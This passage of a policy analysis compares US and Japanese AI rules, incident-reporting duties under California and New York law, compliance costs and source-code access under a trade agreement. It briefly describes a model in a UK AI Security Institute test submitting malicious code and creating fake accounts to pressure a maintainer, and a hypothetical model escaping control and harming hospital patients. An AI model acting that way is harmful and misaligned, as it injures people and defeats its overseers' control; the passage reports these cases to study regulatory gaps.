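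The ministers also expressed "grave concerns" about economic coercion, including "arbitrary export restrictions". The news agency Jiji took this as a reference to China. A Japanese company that had lost access to Anthropic's models in June might also have applied the description to the United States.

Japan, the United States, Britain and seven other countries then signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department released it on November 15, four days before a meeting between Trump and Xi. According to Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), the signatories want to protect the sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, and to keep key technology from hostile countries that could use it for military or intelligence purposes.

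Closer coordination of this sort could lead Japan and the United States to adopt more similar rules on who may buy, own or handle the technology. The councils' request, however, is about how companies should test and manage the AI they sell or use. A bank in Osaka could comply with every export control and still have to prepare two risk assessments for the same lending software.

### Talking, aligning rules and recognising tests

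The table separates promises to talk or cooperate from promises to bring AI rules closer together. None of the texts or reports mentions mutual recognition.

| Document | Talk and cooperation | Alignment of AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Understand each other's guidelines; work on measurement and standards | A goal of harmonised practices and interoperability, "as applicable" |
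| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Cooperate on supply chains, investment security and technology protection | None |
| AI opportunity statement, June 2026 | Cooperate on research, exports and data centres | Shared support for "pro-innovation" regulation, with no common rules |
| Progress statement, October 5, 2026 | Enhanced dialogue; joint research; money for the Indo-Pacific | Work towards best practices for industry standards |
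| G7 chair's statement, October 20, 2026 | Share information on risks and incidents; consider a high-level group | A converging approach to identifying risks, on a voluntary basis |
| Quad plan, October 31, 2026 | More than $85 million for access to AI | None reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Coordinate the protection of sensitive technology | None reported for AI governance |

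The oldest of these documents has the strongest wording on interoperability. The two governments could act on it without a new treaty by telling companies which tests and records they will accept as evidence under both sets of guidance. This would not amount to mutual recognition, but it would give companies much of what the councils wanted for voluntary guidance. It would help frontier developers less, because the US states that regulate them are not party to any of the documents.

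### No direct reply to the councils

Neither government seems to have published a reply to the councils' October 2026 request by early December. The progress statement cannot be a reply, because the State Department released it before the companies had ratified their own statement. The agreements that followed cover some of the same subjects, but the reports on them do not mention the councils.

The silence does not necessarily mean refusal, because the previous year's statement took three months to reach Prime Minister Takaichi. On that timetable, the councils would present the new one in Tokyo in January 2027.

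## Whether interoperable, risk-based rules would work

Japan and the American states could agree on a common incident form fairly easily, because California and New York already ask for the same facts. The form would save a large developer very little money. Interoperable rules would do more good by giving regulators in both countries the same evidence, but confidentiality rules and a gap in Japan's planned law make that harder.

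### One incident and its reports

The developer in the hospital example has annual revenue above $500 million and sells a frontier model in Japan, California and New York. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, its staff discover that they have lost control of the model and that it is interfering with hospital equipment in Tokyo and Los Angeles. Patients are hurt and more are in danger. The example assumes that this is a critical safety incident under both states' laws.

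Because lives are at risk, California's statute (reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack) gives the company 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The company must also report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services by Thursday morning and to California's Office of Emergency Services by February 16, both counted from discovery.

The company must therefore file three reports in the United States and none in Japan, where officials can only ask what happened. If the Diet passes the planned changes to the AI law, the company will have to file a fourth report, with the Japanese government. Illinois's law might require a fifth. These totals exclude anything the hospitals must report to health regulators.

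| Report | Recipient | Due | Could a common form cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent notice | Police, public safety agency or other suitable authority | February 2, 9 a.m. | No; speed matters more than the form |
| New York incident report | Office in the Department of Financial Services | February 4, 9 a.m. | Yes |
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | February 16 | Yes |
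| Japanese report on serious harm, if the bill passes | National government | Undecided | Yes, if Japan asks the same questions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | The same two state offices | Usually every three months | In the two states; Japan's outline has no counterpart |

Large developers must submit the summaries in the last row even if nothing goes wrong. The summaries describe the developers' assessments of whether their internal use of a model could cause a catastrophe. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's wording, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes California's duty as quarterly.

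*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the two states' incident forms have the same four questions. The company gives the date, explains why the event counts as a critical safety incident, describes it briefly in plain words, and states whether its own internal use of the model was involved. It could write one set of answers on Wednesday and send it to both states. If it learned more later, California would let it file an amended report.

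Japan has not written its form yet and could use the same four questions with almost no extra effort. Writing four short answers takes an afternoon, so the time saved would hardly matter to a company of this size. Officials would benefit more, because matching answers would help them see sooner whether reports from two places described the same failure.

### Making one report count everywhere

Even with a common form, the company would have to file it in several places. Japanese officials also could not count on getting a copy from California. According to CalMatters (2025), the state exempts incident reports from its public records law, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the versions that legislators see. The statute lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments.

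From 2027 California will also publish an anonymized yearly summary of incidents. It could help Japanese officials spot a trend, but not investigate a particular model. Japan may therefore be sure of receiving incident reports only if companies also file them there, which is the duplication they want to avoid.

One filing can satisfy every government only if each recognises it in law. California's option to follow a federal rule instead of the state's also covers federal guidance that is strict enough and aims to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. The guidance does not have to require any report to California. New York's office can approve federal laws or guidance in a similar way, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

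This could work without a new American statute because guidance is enough. NIST could work with Japan AISI to write guidance on incident reports, and the two states could approve it. If a developer then told California that it would follow the guidance, failing to do so would violate California law. Japan could provide for accepting the same report in its own bill, which has not yet reached the Diet.

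But the plan needs the consent of the federal government, two states and Japan. The White House has spent a year trying to override state AI laws and may not want to help companies comply with them, though a federal text that replaced the state filings might appeal to it.

For physical goods, the Trump administration has gone beyond interoperability. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, compares ten recent trade agreements. Eight require the partner to admit certain American goods without further testing if the goods already meet American or international requirements. Taiwan, for example, must accept test reports from internationally accredited laboratories.

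This recognition is one-way, because the clauses do not oblige the United States to accept the partner's tests. It also depends on laboratories that know how to test a radio or a car, and nobody can yet provide a similar certification that a frontier model will stay under control.

### What it costs to follow different rules

Companies often complain about the cost of divergent rules, but good measurements of it are scarce. Some of the most detailed figures come from Canada, where federal and provincial rules on AI differ. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, used data from five federal bodies, five provincial bodies and five companies working in several provinces.

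Organisations that assessed a system separately for each jurisdiction (four on average) needed 12 to 16 weeks and 192 to 256 hours of work. They produced three to five sets of documents that overlapped by 60 to 70 percent, and still missed 15 percent of the requirements. Outside experts, when needed, cost another $45,000 to $75,000 per system.

Etemad's firm promotes a single framework for all the Canadian rules, so it benefits if these figures make separate compliance look expensive. Both ends of the range of hours come to exactly 16 hours a week, so they seem to come from a formula rather than a record of time worked. Etemad's claim that the single framework cuts the work to six to eight weeks rests on illustrative scenarios.

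Still, the figures allow a rough estimate for two countries. At three to four weeks per jurisdiction and 16 hours a week, each assessment takes 48 to 64 hours. If a company could reuse 60 to 70 percent of its American assessment in Japan, it would save between

0.6 × 48 ≈ 29 hours and 0.7 × 64 ≈ 45 hours

per system, or about a third of the work for both countries. A start-up with one system would save about a week of one person's time. A bank with 200 systems would save the yearly work of perhaps three to five people. Translation would use up some of that, and overlap between documents is only a rough guide to overlap between tasks.

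The saving also depends on how often the rules conflict. Etemad found 23 overlapping requirements in Canada and only two possible conflicts, but rules from different countries may conflict more often. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes incompatible risk classes, along with competing standards and certification schemes, as the most significant obstacle to interoperable AI regulation. Japan could avoid part of this problem because it has not yet chosen the threshold for its new duties.

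*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the European Union's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. These figures measure the cost of complying with one demanding law, and a company would bear much of it even if every other country adopted the same law.

BSA's *US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026), an August filing by the software trade group, cites a much larger figure. Oxford Economics estimated that Japan could forgo $58.2 billion in economic gains by 2035 if it required all of its AI, from chips to applications, to be domestically owned. Such a requirement would be a much bigger problem than paperwork for two regulators.

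ProMarket, a competition policy publication, published an argument that divergent AI rules lead some firms to leave whole countries and hurt small firms most, because they have fewer people to handle compliance. This is plausible in general, since a week of compliance work takes up a larger share of staff time at a company of five than at a bank. The argument is weaker for the United States and Japan at present, because a small American firm has few binding AI duties in Japan and the strictest US state rules exempt developers with revenue below $500 million. Language and the cost of finding customers probably keep more small firms out of Japan than AI rules do. That could change if either country passes broader laws.

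### How widely industry shares the request

Other business groups have taken similar positions. BSA asked for interoperable, risk-based governance in February 2026 and presented it as building on the digital trade agreement that the Trump and Abe governments had negotiated. Business federations from the G7 countries had also included "digital regulatory interoperability" in Keidanren's *B7 Summit 2025 Joint Statement* (2025).

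The *Agreement between Japan and the United States of America Concerning Digital Trade* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019) already encourages interoperability between the two countries' privacy rules. For cybersecurity, it requires each government to "endeavor to employ" risk-based approaches that rely on consensus standards. The councils are asking for much the same treatment of AI, which makes their request look less novel. However, the agreement's wording is soft, and a government could comply without accepting any foreign documents.

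The industry associations that agree on this also share members, so their agreement is not fully independent. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco belong to both BSA and the American council, although OpenAI belongs to BSA and not the council. Many large companies probably expect interoperable rules to save them money, but their agreement is poor evidence on whether the public would be as safe.

The associations do not always mean the same thing by "risk-based", either. In August, BSA contrasted risk-based requirements with blanket bans on suppliers based on nationality or ownership. The councils use the term for rules that vary with how dangerous an AI system is. A government could satisfy BSA on this point by opening its market to American cloud companies, without changing its AI rules.

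After the June export controls, BSA also made a more urgent request, asking the two governments to promise not to interrupt each other's access to commercial technology. If a specific security threat made an interruption unavoidable, BSA wanted the government responsible to keep it narrow and short and to give as much notice as it could. Such a promise might be worth more than a shared risk assessment to a Japanese company that depends on an American model.

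### Whether the weaker rule would win

Critics of aligning AI rules worry that governments will settle on the looser of two standards, and New York is a recent example. The original RAISE Act would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It also required yearly safety reviews.

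*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a November paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that California's law was too weak to serve as a national model. It praised New York's bill, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A month later, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on condition that legislators amend it. The two states now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster notes, and New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

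But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, a fifth of the time California allows. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm article by Pozza, Scott and White, describes this as one of the law's marked departures from California's. So a government can share definitions and forms with another and still be stricter where it chooses.

The councils' request, as reported, is compatible with either outcome because it calls for shared standards without specifying how strict they should be. Japan and the United States could reduce the danger by agreeing only on definitions, forms and test methods, and letting each government set its own limits and penalties.

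A shared standard could also become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation considered California's law too hard to update, and two governments that had to agree on every change would probably move more slowly than one state. A fixed review date would help, especially since frontier models now change within months.

### Companies proposing rules for themselves

It is fair to be suspicious when companies tell governments how to regulate them. McKay reported in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against California's SB 53. Neither company belongs to the American council, but Google does, and it asked Japan not to impose duties before a model's release.

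Use-based rules would put duties on most of the councils' own members, so self-interest does not fully explain their request. But such rules might add little work for banks and drugmakers, while a general AI law could put them under a second regulator. Google and Microsoft have a clearer interest in passing responsibility to their customers.

A proposal can benefit companies and still be good policy, and companies are well placed to notice when two agencies ask for the same document. As reported, however, this proposal would not require companies to do anything specific beyond what they already do, because it includes no outside audit, required test or penalty. Governments could accept the request and add these themselves, perhaps starting with yearly audits like those in Illinois's law.

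### Dangers that arise before anyone uses a model

A more serious problem is that use-based rules leave a gap before deployment. During a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

The test ran with safeguards off and internet access on, so it does not show how the model normally behaves for customers. But no bank, hospital or employer was using the model, so rules about lending, diagnosis or hiring would not have applied. The same thing could happen in a developer's laboratory months before release.

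California and New York cover some of this danger through summaries of internal risk and an incident-form question about internal use. Japan's outline does not, because the new duties would apply only to systems that people in Japan already use to some extent. Suppose the developer had not yet released the model when the hospital incident happened in February 2027, and only its own staff could use it. The company might then owe reports to California and New York but none to Japan, even though the model had injured patients in Tokyo.

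The councils asked for rules that depend on risk as well as use, and a risk-based rule can require tests of what a model can do before anyone outside the company gets access. This approach works only if governments place duties on developers before release, which Google opposed. For frontier models, rules based on risk would differ from rules based on use, and the reported request does not settle which should come first. There is little conflict for a program that sorts job applications, and rules based on use are probably the better choice there.

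### Whether regulators may look inside a model

Officials who test a frontier model may want to see its source code, the instructions that programmers write. Shota Watanabe of Nomura Research Institute pointed out in an article for the Japan Economic Foundation that AI safety assessments may require such disclosure. But under Article 17 of the 2019 digital trade agreement, neither government may require access to source code owned by a company from the other country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using the software.

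The article has an exception that lets a regulator or court order a company to preserve its code and make it available for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". The authority must protect the code from unauthorised disclosure, and the company keeps its trade secret claim. The industry group BSA acknowledged in 2023 that regulators may have a legitimate interest in source code for a specific investigation.

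After the hospital incident, Japan could therefore make the American developer show its code to investigators, but it could not demand the code of every American model as a condition of entering the Japanese market. A rule that Japan AISI must inspect the code of each frontier model before release would be harder to classify. The government could call each visit a specific inspection, and the company could reply that an inspection required of everyone is a condition of sale. The company seems to have the better argument, but the text does not settle the question.

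Many tests do not require source code. To count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, for example, a laboratory needs only access to the model. Officials might also ask for the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. The agreement does not define source code, and it defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps", which fits an ordinary program better than weights. A demand for weights might therefore fall outside the ban, though a developer would surely contest that.

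The agreement's general exceptions leave governments more room. Several come from the World Trade Organization's rules on services, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government that relied on this one would have to show that the inspection was necessary and not a disguised barrier to trade. The security exception is easier to use, because each government may take the measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Inspecting a model that could help attack a power grid would fit this exception well, but inspecting one that treated loan applicants unfairly would not. The agreement does not cover government purchases, so a ministry could ask for source code before buying an AI system.

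Regulators have ample freedom to inspect a model they have reason to think is dangerous, but much less freedom to read every developer's code routinely. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for digital trade rules of this kind, partly, according to Watanabe, so that it could still write AI laws later. The Trump administration has since brought the source code clause back. CCIA lists a version of it, with an exception for regulators, in all ten of the recent trade agreements.

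Malaysia's version gives regulators more power than Japan's. It also lets the government require access to software for critical infrastructure, where this is needed to keep the infrastructure working, and require changes to code so that software complies with the law. Japan and the United States can amend their agreement in writing, and adding a similar sentence about safety tests before release would remove most of the doubt.
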